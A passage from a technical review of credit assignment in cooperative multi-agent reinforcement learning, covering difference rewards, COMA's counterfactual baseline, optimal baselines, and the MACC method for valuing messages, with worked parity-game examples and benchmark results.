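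In mid-sized games, the resulting players were more than 15% less exploitable than those trained with tuned versions of IPPO, MAPPO and two other methods. Exploitability measures how much a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply. Fan and Farina did not test agents that send messages to partners, so the benefit to a sender is predicted from the mathematics. Their method also treats simultaneous moves as a sequence, and the critic values each move before the next player has answered. Such a critic would value a message correctly even when the receiver answers within the same step.

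Engineers still use the 2017 design and its descendants. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) treats a robot's arm and gripper as two agents that share a centralised critic in MADDPG's style, so that neither has to learn against a changing partner. *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its critic both the agents' joint history and the global state, as Lyu and colleagues recommend.

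## How does a counterfactual baseline give one agent its share of the credit?

A critic that values a team's joint action gives every agent the same score, including an agent that did nothing useful. A counterfactual baseline gives each agent its own score by estimating what the team would have earned if that agent had acted differently while the others acted the same, and subtracting that estimate from the shared score. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) brought the idea into deep reinforcement learning in 2017, but the idea is older and was first applied to rewards.

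### Difference rewards

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer studied how to reward agents, programs that each learn from their own reward, so that a large group of them does well as a whole. They wanted each agent's reward to be aligned with the team's, so that any change of action that raises one also raises the other, and to depend mostly on what that agent does. The shared team reward is perfectly aligned, but in a large group it depends mostly on everyone else. Wolpert and Tumer compare it to stock options, which motivate people better in small companies because employees of a large one can hardly see their own effect on the share price.

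A *difference reward* has the first property and usually much more of the second. It is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if agent *i* had taken a default action c<sub>i</sub> instead:

$$D_i = r(s,\mathbf{a}) - r\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},c_i)\big).$$

Here *s* is the state of the world, **a** is the joint action, and **a**<sub>−i</sub> is the other agents' actions. The second term does not depend on what agent *i* did, so *i* can raise D<sub>i</sub> only by raising the team's reward. Anything the others contributed on their own appears in both terms and cancels. Suppose ten agents each add +1 or −1 to the team's reward at random. In the team's total, one agent's contribution is added to the sum of the other nine, which has a standard deviation of 3. If the default action adds nothing, the difference reward is exactly the agent's own +1 or −1.

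How well the team learns depends heavily on the default. Wolpert and Tumer tested three defaults in a game where players choose which night of the week to visit a bar, and everyone's enjoyment falls if a night is too empty or too crowded. The first was staying at home, which amounts to removing the player from the game. The second was attending every night, and the third was attending a seventh of every night, which no player could do. When each player had to choose one night, the team converged to the optimum with the fractional default, did quite well with staying at home, and did poorly with attending every night. The plain team reward did worse as the number of players grew.

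The *aristocrat utility* removes the need to pick a default. It subtracts the agent's average result, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each action:

$$r(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{b}\pi_i(b)\,r\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},b)\big).$$

Wolpert and Tumer show that, under mild approximations, no other difference reward depends less on the other agents than the aristocrat utility does. Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* tested this utility with 100 agents, each deciding whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set so that the errors in the set would cancel out. Over 1,000 runs, agents with the aristocrat utility did best, and agents with the team reward had difficulty learning. With 1,000 agents, the aristocrat utility beat a simple greedy search by up to a factor of twenty.

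But the formula contains the agent's own probabilities, which change as the agent learns, so the reward changes too. Wolpert and Tumer call this a self-consistency problem and usually avoid it by fixing a default instead.

Both kinds of reward also require the trainer to know what the team would have earned from a combination of actions it never took. If no formula gives the answer, the trainer needs a simulator it can reset to the same moment and rerun once for each agent. A difference reward can also miss real contributions. If a door needs two agents to open it and only one has arrived, removing that agent changes nothing, so it gets no credit for being there.

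### COMA

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the simulator with a centralised critic. (The first author also led the work on RIAL and DIAL.) The critic estimates Q(s, **a**), the expected return after a joint action. The score for agent *i*, its *counterfactual advantage*, is

$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{b}\pi_i(b|h_i)\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},b)\big),$$

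where h<sub>i</sub> is everything agent *i* has observed and done so far. This is the aristocrat utility with the reward replaced by a Q-value, so it also counts rewards that arrive later. The sum is the baseline. COMA multiplies the advantage by the gradient of log π<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>|h<sub>i</sub>), as in any policy gradient.

The self-consistency problem disappears because the baseline, which we can call *b*, has no effect on the average update. For any fixed state and any fixed actions of the other agents,

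$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\big[\,b\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i|h_i)\,\big] &= b\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i|h_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i|h_i)\\
&= b\sum_{a_i}\nabla\pi_i(a_i|h_i)\\
&= b\,\nabla 1 = 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line moves *b* outside the average, which is allowed because *b* doesn't depend on agent *i*'s action. The second rewrites the gradient of log π, as in the derivation of the score-based update, and the third uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. The baseline changes whenever the policy changes, but its average contribution stays at zero. The proof also assumes that the other agents' actions don't depend on a<sub>i</sub> within the same step, which holds when all agents act at once.

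The baseline requires a Q-value for every action the agent might have taken. A critic with one output for each joint action would need 100,000 outputs for five agents with ten actions each. COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and has one output for each of agent *i*'s own actions, so it needs only ten outputs. One pass through the network gives every Q-value in the formula.

1. The agents play a batch of episodes with their current policies.
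2. The critic learns from these episodes, moving its prediction for each joint action that occurred towards a mixture of the rewards that followed and its own later predictions.
3. For each agent and each step, the critic outputs the values of all that agent's actions. The trainer subtracts their weighted average from the value of the action taken.
4. The policies take one policy-gradient step with these advantages, and the trainer discards the episodes.

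Foerster and colleagues prove that, under the usual assumptions for policy gradients, this procedure converges to a local optimum. This does not help agents avoid traps such as the one in the Climb Game.

### The parity game with a baseline

Suppose again that the receiver reads the sender's bit one step later and follows the rule with probability 0.6. Ignoring the discount, an exact critic assigns a value of +0.2 to the right bit, *m* = *s*<sub>1</sub>, and −0.2 to the wrong one. If the sender chooses at random, the baseline is 0, so the advantages are also +0.2 and −0.2.

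If the sender already sends the right bit 90% of the time, the baseline rises to 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.16. The right bit then has an advantage of only +0.04, because the sender usually sends it, and the wrong bit has an advantage of −0.36.

To compare the noise, let a logistic function of one parameter θ set the probability of the right bit, as in the earlier example. When that probability is 90%, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.1 for the right bit and −0.9 for the wrong one. Every score in the table changes θ by 0.036 on average, which is the true gradient.

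| Score for the message | Change to θ after the right bit (90% of games) | Change to θ after the wrong bit (10% of games) | Standard deviation | Games until the average is two standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The return, +1 or −1 | +0.1 or −0.1 | +0.9 or −0.9 | 0.298 | 274 |
| The critic's value, no baseline | +0.02 | +0.18 | 0.048 | 7 |
| COMA's advantage | +0.004 | +0.324 | 0.096 | 28 |

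COMA's updates are about a third as noisy as those from raw returns, and none of them is in the wrong direction. Both improvements come from the critic, which averages over the receiver's random answer. The baseline doubles the noise that remains.

The baseline does badly here because the values of the two messages are already centred on zero. If the team also received a flat bonus of 10 in every game, the critic's values would be 10.2 and 9.8. The standard deviation would then rise from 0.048 to 2.95 without a baseline, but stay at 0.096 with COMA's. COMA's baseline also cancels the effect of teammates' actions in the same step, if that effect adds to the return separately from the message. This is an advantage over a baseline that depends only on the situation, which does not account for what the teammates did this time.

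Assuming an exact critic leaves out the games needed to train it. The critic has to learn the gap between +0.2 and −0.2 from rewards of +1 and −1, and a sender that is right 90% of the time rarely sends the wrong bit. The observed gap takes about 270 games to reach two standard errors, nearly the same as the 274 in the table's first row. The critic averages the receiver's answers for the sender, but it needs those games to learn the averages, and the receiver may change in the meantime.

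### A better baseline

In *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) worked out how much noise each source adds to an agent's gradient, assuming exact critics. The gradient is noisier with a joint critic and no baseline than with a private critic, and the bound on this excess noise grows in proportion to the number of other agents. With COMA's baseline, the bound does not depend on the number of agents. Noise from the agent's own random choice of action remains, and can be large when one of its actions matters much more than the rest.

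They then derived the baseline that minimises the noise. COMA weights each action's value by its probability. The optimal baseline also weights it by the squared size of the gradient of its log-probability. For a policy that computes its probabilities with the usual softmax function, the weight of action *b* is proportional to

$$\pi(b)\Big(1+\sum_{c}\pi(c)^2-2\pi(b)\Big),$$

which favours rare actions. That makes sense because a rare action moves the parameters a long way when it does occur.

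In the parity game with the sender right 90% of the time, this formula gives a weight of 0.1 to the right bit and 0.9 to the wrong one. The optimal baseline is therefore 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.16, the negative of COMA's. The right bit now scores +0.36 and the wrong bit −0.04, and both change θ by +0.036, so the noise is gone. This always happens with two actions and an exact critic. The optimal baseline helps much less if the score is computed from the raw return, because the receiver's random answer still adds noise. It then only reduces the standard deviation from 0.298 to 0.294.

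With more than two actions, some noise remains. Kuba and colleagues give an example with three actions, which have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values 2, 1 and 100. Replacing COMA's baseline of 11.7 with the optimal one, about 43.7, reduces the variance from 1,015 to 673.

In experiments by Kuba and colleagues, the optimal baseline improved COMA on three easy maps of a StarCraft benchmark and a multi-agent version of PPO on harder ones. On one map, the PPO agents went from never winning to winning 90% of the time. On simulated robots, where each agent controls some of the joints, the baseline reduced fluctuations in the gradient's size by only 3% to 9%. The PPO experiments left out generalised advantage estimation, which PPO normally uses, because the optimal baseline needs a critic that takes in actions. The results therefore show that the baseline helps this version of PPO, but not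 that it beats the usual one.

### The StarCraft experiments

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit against the game's built-in opponent. They could not use difference rewards, because nobody could reset the game to an exact moment and replay it. Each agent saw only as far as its weapons could reach, and it could move in a direction, attack a particular enemy, stop or do nothing. All agents shared a reward equal to the damage they inflicted minus half the damage they took, plus bonuses for kills and for winning.

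The experiments compare the method with alternatives to separate the effects of its parts. Central-QV uses one central network to estimate Q and another to estimate V, the value of the situation before anyone acts, and the score is Q − V. In central-V, the critic learns only V. Independent actor-critic gives each agent a critic that sees only what the agent sees. The researchers ran 35 trials of every method on every map, and the table gives the average percentage of battles won.

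| Battle | COMA | Central-QV | Central-V | Independent critics (better of two versions) | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87 | 83 | 83 | 56 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 81 | 71 | 67 | 63 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 82 | 76 | 65 | 57 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47 | 39 | 36 | 27 | 63 |

COMA did best of the learning methods in every scenario, and centralising the critic made the largest difference. The comparison with central-QV tests the counterfactual baseline. COMA beat central-QV by 4 points with three marines, 10 with five marines, 6 with wraiths and 8 with the mixed team. Given the reported 95% intervals, only the gain with wraiths is clearly larger than the uncertainty. The gains with five marines and the mixed team are about equal to it, and the gain with three marines is smaller. Foerster and colleagues call the baseline crucial, which is too strong for gains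 of this size. The comparison also doesn't completely isolate the baseline. Both terms in COMA's advantage come from the same network, so an error common to all of an agent's actions cancels, while the errors of central-QV's two networks may not.

The hand-written rule, which tells the units to advance and concentrate their fire, won the mixed battle more often than any learning method did on average. Foerster and colleagues also compared COMA with published controllers that see the whole map, using only COMA's best agents. On the mixed battle, those agents won 65% of the time, and the best published controller won 90%.

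### How COMA fared later

COMA has mostly fared badly in later comparisons. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), which turned these battles into a standard benchmark, found that three methods based on Q-learning all significantly outperformed it. COMA did poorly on four of the five easiest maps. The paper attributes COMA's weaker results to its having to discard experience after each update, whereas Q-learning can reuse it.

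That cannot be the whole explanation. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared eleven algorithms on fully cooperative tasks and ranked COMA among the lowest overall. Two of the other algorithms, MAA2C and MAPPO, also discard their experience, and their critics estimate only the value of the situation. The table shows average returns on four of the tasks.

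| Task | COMA | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect food together, 3 agents on an 8×8 grid | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Cook and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen | 0.2 | 286.8 | 280.0 |
| Open a series of rooms, 4 agents | −4,392 | −282 | −136 |
| Cover landmarks without colliding, 4 agents | −1,177 | −1,190 | −971 |

Papadopoulos and colleagues used five runs per method and a software library's default settings, so tuning might narrow the gaps. Still, MAA2C closely resembles the central-V method that COMA outperformed in 2017.

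*Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports poor results for COMA on every task in two generations of the StarCraft benchmark. It repeats a suggestion that the cause is relative overgeneralisation, in which agents prefer a mediocre action because it is safe whatever their teammates do, as in the Climb Game. This probably explains some failures, but a baseline doesn't change the average update, so with good critics MAA2C should have the same problem.

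A likelier reason is that the methods use their critics differently. MAA2C and MAPPO score an action mainly by the rewards that followed it, and use the critic mostly as a baseline. An error in the baseline adds noise to the policy update but doesn't change its average. COMA uses the critic for both the action's value and the baseline, so if the critic misjudges the difference in value between two actions, the average update is wrong.

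Other results are more favorable to COMA. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested a version with separate networks for the value and the baseline. This version outperformed ordinary single-agent PPO on standard cooperative tasks but fell well behind the paper's own method, MA-POCA, when agents could die or join during the task.

### Checking the credit itself

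These comparisons show how well the agents performed, but not whether COMA gave them the right credit. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) checked the credit directly, using a simulated fire that the trainer can restore to any moment and replay. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) each choose among 20 combinations of movement and firefighting. The burn score measures how much of the map burned and for how long, so lower is better. The learning algorithm is MAPPO throughout.

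| What each agent learns from | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 26.6% |
| Reward for treating cells at or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward, from replaying one step without the agent's firefighting | 20.9% |
| Advantage from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat the shared reward in all eight pairs of runs. Using the same random numbers for the spread of the fire in both versions of a step was important for this result, because separate random numbers made the variance of the credit 934 times larger.

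Moghaddasi then took four of the trained critics and replayed each of an agent's 20 actions to the end of the episode. The critics' predictions explained 91% to 95% of the variation in the team's return. But the credit they gave to single actions was 9 to 16 times too large, and 20 to 42 times too large in a more precise test with 64 replays per action. PPO rescales its advantages, so a constant factor would be harmless by itself. A more worrying result is that the critics ranked the 20 actions almost identically for crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before training. They also gave credit at moments when none of the 20 actions had changed the outcome in any replay.

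The critic learns only from the action each agent took, so it has to estimate the values of the other 19 actions from other moments. The spread of the fire also affects the return far more than one agent's choice does, so a critic can predict returns well and still be badly wrong about the differences between actions.

The study covers only one environment and one implementation, and half of the policies that learned from the critic got stuck at extreme outputs. Removing the limit that caused this did not help, as the burn score was still 27.3%. Even 256 replays per action were too few to rank the actions correctly, so the study shows that the credit has the wrong size but not how often a worse action gets more credit. The result agrees with *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020), which, according to Moghaddasi, found that exact difference rewards outperform COMA.

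### When the action is a message

None of the agents in the StarCraft or wildfire experiments sent messages. An attack or a line of cleared ground changes the world directly, so it makes sense to hold the other agents' actions fixed and ask what one agent's action added. But a message affects the reward only if another agent reads it and behaves differently.

Difference rewards have a serious problem when a message affects the reward only through the receiver's later action. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* gives each agent the discounted sum of its own difference rewards from the current step on, with the other agents' actions at each step held fixed. In the parity game this sum is always zero for the sender, because sending the bit brings no reward at step 1 and the receiver's answer is held fixed at step 2. Even a perfect simulator would help only if it let the receiver answer again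 after the message changed.

COMA does better because its critic estimates the whole return that follows a message. The baseline holds the other agents' current actions fixed, but the critic can still learn that one bit leads to better answers than the other at the next step. It has to learn this from returns alone, including how the receiver reacts to messages it seldom gets, and Moghaddasi's results suggest that such critics are weak on these rare messages. If the receiver's policy changes, the critic's estimates still reflect the old protocol until it has seen enough new games. The trainer often has the receiver's policy and could compute its response to the other message directly. MACC, which uses COMA as a point of comparison, does this.

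If the receiver responds to the message within the same step, every advantage is zero, for the same reason that MADDPG's slope was zero, even though the true gradient is not zero. The proof that the baseline does not bias the gradient fails here because the baseline includes an action that depends on the message.

The baseline is hard to compute for long messages because it averages over everything the agent might have done. This is easy for a few bits, but a ten-symbol message with 30 possible symbols in each place has about 590 trillion alternatives, too many for a critic to have an output for each. Foerster and colleagues suggest estimating the average from samples when actions are continuous, and sampling could work for long messages too. Others replace the average with a single default action, which again raises the question of how to choose the default. *A Self-Evolving Default Action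 for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) is a recent attempt to answer it.

*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to what a sender needs. Like COMA, its method, LEICA, uses an average over the agent's own policy as the baseline, but it compares the direct change caused by the agent's action with the average change under that policy. It then weights that change by how much it influences the later response and by how much the response matters to the return. Unlike COMA, it does not take the other agents' actual actions as given.

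## How can training ask what the receiver would have done with another message?

The trainer can calculate the value of a message instead of learning it from past games. It gives the receiver's current policy a message that nobody sent, finds the probability of each action, and calculates the team's expected return. Vanneste and colleagues built multi-agent counterfactual communication (MACC) on this idea in 2020.

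### Computing a message's value

In MACC, each agent can have two policies, one for its environment actions and one for its messages. Both learn from a score that multiplies the gradient of the log-probability, as in COMA. One centralised critic, Q<sub>u</sub>, estimates the return after a joint action and takes no messages as input. The trainer computes the values of messages rather than fitting a critic for them.

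Let **m** be the messages that all the senders emit at step *t*, and M(**m**) the messages that the receivers get at step *t* + 1. The value of **m** through the receivers' next actions is

$$Q_{cu}(\mathbf m)=\sum_{\mathbf u}\pi\big(\mathbf u\mid o_{t+1},M(\mathbf m)\big)\;Q_u(s_{t+1},\mathbf u),$$

where the sum runs over every joint action **u** that the receivers could take. For one sender and one recorded step, the calculation goes as follows.

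1. The trainer looks up the recorded state and observations at step *t* + 1. They stay valid for any message, because a message sent at step *t* cannot change the world before somebody has read it.
2. For each message the sender might have sent, the trainer runs the receivers' current policies with that message in place of the real one. The other senders' messages stay as they were.
3. It multiplies the probability of each joint action by the critic's value for that action and adds up the results.
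4. It subtracts the sender's average over its own possible messages, which gives the advantage

$$A_i(\mathbf m)=Q_c(\mathbf m)-\sum_{m'}\pi_i(m'\mid o_i)\,Q_c(m',\mathbf m_{-i}).$$

Here **m**<sub>−i</sub> stands for the other senders' messages, and Q<sub>c</sub> is Q<sub>cu</sub> plus a term for messages that influence later messages.

With one receiver, the difference in value between two messages is

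$$Q_{cu}(m)-Q_{cu}(m')=\sum_a\big[\pi(a|m)-\pi(a|m')\big]\,Q_u(a).$$

A message therefore earns credit only if the receiver would act differently on it and the different actions differ in value. The earlier social influence reward credits the sender for the change in behaviour alone. If the critic's estimates are off by the same amount for every action, the error cancels out of the sum for the message's credit, but errors in the estimated differences between actions remain, and Moghaddasi found errors of this kind in COMA-style critics.

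### The parity game with no message critic

In the parity game, the action critic has to learn only that the reward is (−1)<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub>+*s*<sub>2</sub>+*a*</sup>. Each of the eight combinations of bits always gives the same reward, whatever the receiver's policy.

Suppose *s*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *s*<sub>2</sub> = 0, so the winning action is 1, and the receiver follows the rule *a* = *s*<sub>2</sub> XOR *m* with probability 0.6. The trainer runs the receiver on both messages and gets an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for *m* = 1 and −0.2 for *m* = 0. If the sender chooses at random, these values average to zero, so they are also the advantages. Every play then moves the sender's parameter by +0.1, whereas REINFORCE sometimes moves it in the wrong direction.

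When the receiver's probability rises to 0.9, the next calculation gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it falls to 0.4, the next result is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the sign flips. With MADDPG's critic, the sign would flip only after the slow copy of the receiver's policy crossed one half, and COMA's critic would need a few hundred new games.

MACC also works if the receiver answers within the same time step. COMA and MADDPG give the sender no learning signal in that case because they hold the receiver's recorded action fixed, whereas MACC recomputes the receiver's action for each message. Vanneste and colleagues handle this case by replacing *t* + 1 with *t* in the formulas.

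Some noise remains once the sender prefers one message. If it already sends the right bit 90% of the time, the advantages are +0.04 for the right bit and −0.36 for the wrong one, the same as with COMA and a perfect critic, so the updates vary with the message the sender draws. A trainer could remove this noise by summing over all the messages, since it has the value of each, but MACC as published scores only the message sent.

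The parity game is an easy case for the method in one respect, because it ends after the receiver's answer. In a longer game, Q<sub>u</sub> includes the rewards that follow the answer. These depend on how the agents will behave later, so the action critic goes out of date as they learn. To limit this, Vanneste and colleagues train the critic on old records, but for the next step they sample new messages from the current message policies, then new actions from policies that have read those messages, and use the result in the critic's target.

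### Several receivers

The number of critic values in the exact sum grows exponentially with the number of receivers. With five possible moves for each receiver and four possible messages, the trainer needs 4 × 5 = 20 critic values for one receiver, 2,500 for four, and about 1.6 million for eight. It must compute them again for every sender at every step. Vanneste and colleagues propose two approximations.

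The **sample-mean** method draws *n* joint actions from the receivers' policies and averages the critic's values for them. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[Q_u;\,\pi\big]}{n},$$

the variance of the critic's value when all the receivers choose at random, divided by the number of samples. In the parity game at 0.6, the value of a single sampled answer is +1 or −1 and its variance is 0.96. It takes 24 samples to bring the standard deviation down to 0.2, the size of the value itself.

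The **agent-based** method picks one receiver, sums exactly over its actions, and samples the other receivers' actions. It repeats this for each receiver and averages the results. The variance has the same form, but only the sampled receivers' choices contribute to it. With a single receiver there is nothing to sample, so the estimate is exact. The number of critic values grows with the sum of the receivers' action counts instead of their product, so the method needs 160 values for eight receivers instead of 1.6 million.

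The agent-based method does not always beat plain sampling for the same amount of computation. Suppose two receivers each win +1 or −1 as in the parity game, and the team earns the average. An estimate from one sampled pair of answers has a variance of 0.48. One agent-based sample halves that to 0.24 but needs two critic values. Averaging two ordinary samples also gives 0.24. The agent-based method gains more when one receiver's choice accounts for most of the variance and the trainer sums over that receiver's choices.

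### Messages that lead to other messages

Some messages pay off only through another message. If a sender can reach the receiver only through a broker, the sender's message has no effect on anybody's next action, so Q<sub>cu</sub> gives every message the same value. MACC therefore adds a second term:

$$Q_c(\mathbf m_t)=Q_{cu}(\mathbf m_t)+\gamma_c\,Q_{cc}(\mathbf m_t),$$

$$Q_{cc}(\mathbf m_t)=\mathbb E\big[\,Q_c(\mathbf m_{t+1})\,\big],$$

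where the agents draw their next messages **m**<sub>t+1</sub> after reading **m**<sub>t</sub>. The discount γ<sub>c</sub> is the ordinary discount, raised to the power of the delay if messages take longer than one step.

The value at one step depends on the value at the next, so the trainer works backwards from the end of the recorded episode to the start. A message sent at the last step reaches nobody, so its value is zero. Only the agent-based approximation works here, because the trainer has the next step's values only for combinations in which one agent's message differs from the recorded one.

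Suppose the parity game has a broker that passes on the sender's bit correctly with probability 0.9, and a receiver that follows the rule with probability 0.6. The true bit is worth 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.16 before discounting. If the broker is right only 60% of the time, the value falls to 0.04. If the broker ignores the sender, the value is zero, however good the receiver is. The sender therefore gets no signal until every agent down the chain responds at least a little to the message it receives.

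The recursion uses the recorded states throughout. This is exact for a broker that only relays messages, because relaying does not change the state. It is an approximation when a message also changes how an agent moves, because the state two steps later would have been different.

### A loss that pushes receivers to respond

Like the gradient in DIAL and the slope in MADDPG, the computed values teach the sender nothing while the receiver ignores messages.

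Vanneste and colleagues add an optional term to the receiver's training objective, which they call the social loss:

$$\mathcal L_{social}=-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{x=1}^{k}\Big|\pi(\cdot\mid o,\mu)-\pi(\cdot\mid o,\mu^{(x)})\Big|.$$

Here μ is the incoming message of *k* bits, μ<sup>(x)</sup> is the same message with bit *x* flipped, and λ sets the strength of the term. Training minimises the loss, so it pushes the receiver to act differently when a bit changes.

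In the parity game, flipping the bit changes the probability of each action by |2*p* − 1|, where *p* is the probability that the receiver follows the rule. The loss pushes *p* toward 0 or 1, whichever is closer. Either works, because the sender can adopt the matching code.

Vanneste and colleagues found that the absolute difference worked better than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. They attribute this to the absolute difference being linear, and the parity game illustrates why that could matter. At *p* = 0.51, the absolute difference for one action has a slope of 2, while the divergence has a slope of only about 0.16. The divergence flattens out as the two distributions approach each other, so its push is weak just where the receiver needs it.

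The loss rewards any response, useful or not. A receiver that ignores its own bit and plays *a* = *m* changes its action completely when the message flips, so it gets the full bonus. But the same message then scores +1 when *s*<sub>2</sub> = 0 and −1 when *s*<sub>2</sub> = 1, and because the sender cannot see *s*<sub>2</sub>, these scores cancel out on average. Only the team's reward can teach the receiver the right response, and only once the sender's bit carries some information. The strength λ therefore needs tuning, and a large value could keep a receiver responding to messages that it should ignore.

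### The experiments

Vanneste and colleagues tested MACC on four tasks in the simulated two-dimensional world that Lowe and colleagues had used. In each task, the agents must reach target landmarks, and the reward depends on the average distance from the targets. Messages are two bits long.

- Speaker-listener: one sender knows the target, and one receiver moves.
- Simple reference: each of two agents knows the other's target, so both must send, receive and move.
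- Three receivers: one sender tells three receivers the colour of their targets, which lie in different places for each of them.
- Broker: the sender can reach the receiver only through a third agent.

The table shows the average reward over the last 10% of training, where scores closer to zero are better.

| Task | MACC, exact | MACC, exact, no social loss | MACC, sample mean | MACC, agent-based | COMA | MADDPG |
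|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-listener | −14.10 | −13.95 | −17.15 | −14.11 | −28.17 | −25.19 |
| Simple reference | −14.56 | −14.39 | −14.51 | −14.32 | −56.03 | −37.80 |
| Three receivers | −14.01 | −21.18 | −14.82 | −14.66 | −30.51 | −37.62 |
| Broker | −23.94 | −33.74 | −23.71 | −23.74 | −33.79 | −34.21 |

On the first three tasks, MACC scored close to −15 or slightly better, which Vanneste and colleagues treat as a sign of a valid protocol. COMA and MADDPG scored far lower. On the speaker-listener task, however, they learned a basic protocol sooner than MACC, whose senders get little signal until the receivers' policies begin to respond.

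Removing the social loss slowed learning on the first two tasks but did not change the final score. The loss raised the score by about 7 points with three receivers and by about 10 with the broker, where MACC without it did no better than COMA. MACC's advantage on the broker task therefore appears to come from the social loss, or from combining it with computed message values, and not from the message values alone. COMA and MADDPG had no such loss, and nobody tried adding one to them. Even with the loss, MACC reached only about −24 with the broker, which Vanneste and colleagues attribute to a local optimum.

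A second test used the matching game from the discretisation studies, with only the numbers 0 and 1. A perfect team earns 1.

| Agents | MACC, exact | MACC, exact, no social loss | MACC, sample mean | MACC, agent-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The approximations do worse at six agents, the sample mean more so than the agent-based one. The sample mean scores 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.13, and the agent-based approximation scores 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so the gap between them is smaller than either standard deviation. The test compares versions of MACC as the team grows and includes no other method.

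### How far to trust the comparison

Vanneste and colleagues ran each method five times, dropped the best and worst runs, and averaged the other three. Because they did this for every method, the rule does not directly favour MACC, but it hides rare failures. A method that got stuck in one run out of five would look reliable in the table, and reliability is much of what people want to know about learned communication.

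The baselines were also at a disadvantage. In the simple reference task, COMA had a single policy that chose among 20 combinations of five moves and four messages, while MACC had separate policies for moves and messages. Vanneste and colleagues name this large action space as one cause of COMA's collapse to −56.03. Testing COMA with two separate policies would have shown how much of the gap between COMA and MACC comes from computing message values and how much from separating moves from messages. Foerster and colleagues had already made that separation for Q-values in 2016. MADDPG used the settings from its 2017 paper, while the other methods used settings found by grid search.

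An independent benchmark supports part of the result. In one set of tuned runs by Papoudakis and colleagues on the speaker-listener task, COMA scored −26.50, far below the −17 that a receiver gets by walking to the middle. MADDPG scored −12.73, not far behind the best methods. These scores can't be compared directly with those of Vanneste and colleagues, who use a different scale and put the threshold for a basic protocol at about −35. Still, COMA does seem weak on this task, and tuned MADDPG should probably rank higher than it does in MACC's comparison.

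Vanneste and colleagues did not compare MACC with DIAL or RIAL. They chose COMA and MADDPG as baselines because both use a centralised critic and can train discrete messages without a differentiable channel, which is a fair reason to leave out DIAL but not RIAL. The closest thing to a comparison with DIAL is in *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning*, from the same research group. There, most versions of DIAL with a centralised critic for the actions scored between −13.1 and −15.2 on the speaker-listener task, and MACC's −14.1 falls within that range. If the two set-ups are alike, MACC matched gradient-based training on this easy task without passing a gradient through the message, but nobody has compared them directly.

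The journal version, *Learning to communicate using a communication critic and counterfactual reasoning* (2025), describes the same four particle scenarios and matrix game in its abstract. The evidence for the method still comes from small simulated tasks with messages of a few bits.

### What the trainer must have access to

MACC and DIAL both use the receiver's network to train the sender, but MACC only runs it forwards and never differentiates it. The receiver could therefore be a lookup table, a program with hard-coded rules, or a model on another machine that returns action probabilities. The sample-mean version needs only sampled actions. The message can be a discrete symbol from the start of training, so the receiver never trains on blends of symbols that won't occur after training.

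In return, the trainer has to meet several demands that a gradient would avoid.

- It must be able to query the receivers with the exact observations they had at the time. Vanneste and colleagues assume full access to every agent's policy. They suggest that a learned model of the other agents could replace it, as in one version of MADDPG.
- It must know what each receiver would have got for any message sent. On a noisy link, that means simulating the noise or sending the alternatives through the real link.
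- It must have a critic that judges joint actions well, including actions that the receivers seldom take.
- It must go through all the sender's possible messages. Two bits give four, and ten bits give 1,024, whereas DIAL needs only one derivative per bit. Long messages rule out the exact calculation.

MACC's score does have the advantage of estimating the team's return, whereas DIAL's gradient serves the receiver's predictions.

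### Difference rewards without a critic

MACC's third demand, a good joint critic, is the hardest to meet in a large team, because the critic's input grows with every agent and its training target keeps moving. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* avoids the problem by applying the counterfactual calculation to the reward itself. The method, Dr.Reinforce, scores each action of agent *i* with a *difference return*,

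$$\Delta G_t^i=\sum_{l\ge 0}\gamma^l\Big[r_{t+l}-\sum_b\pi_i(b)\,R\big(s_{t+l},(b,\mathbf a_{-i,t+l})\big)\Big],$$

where *R* is the reward function. Each bracket is Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility for one step.

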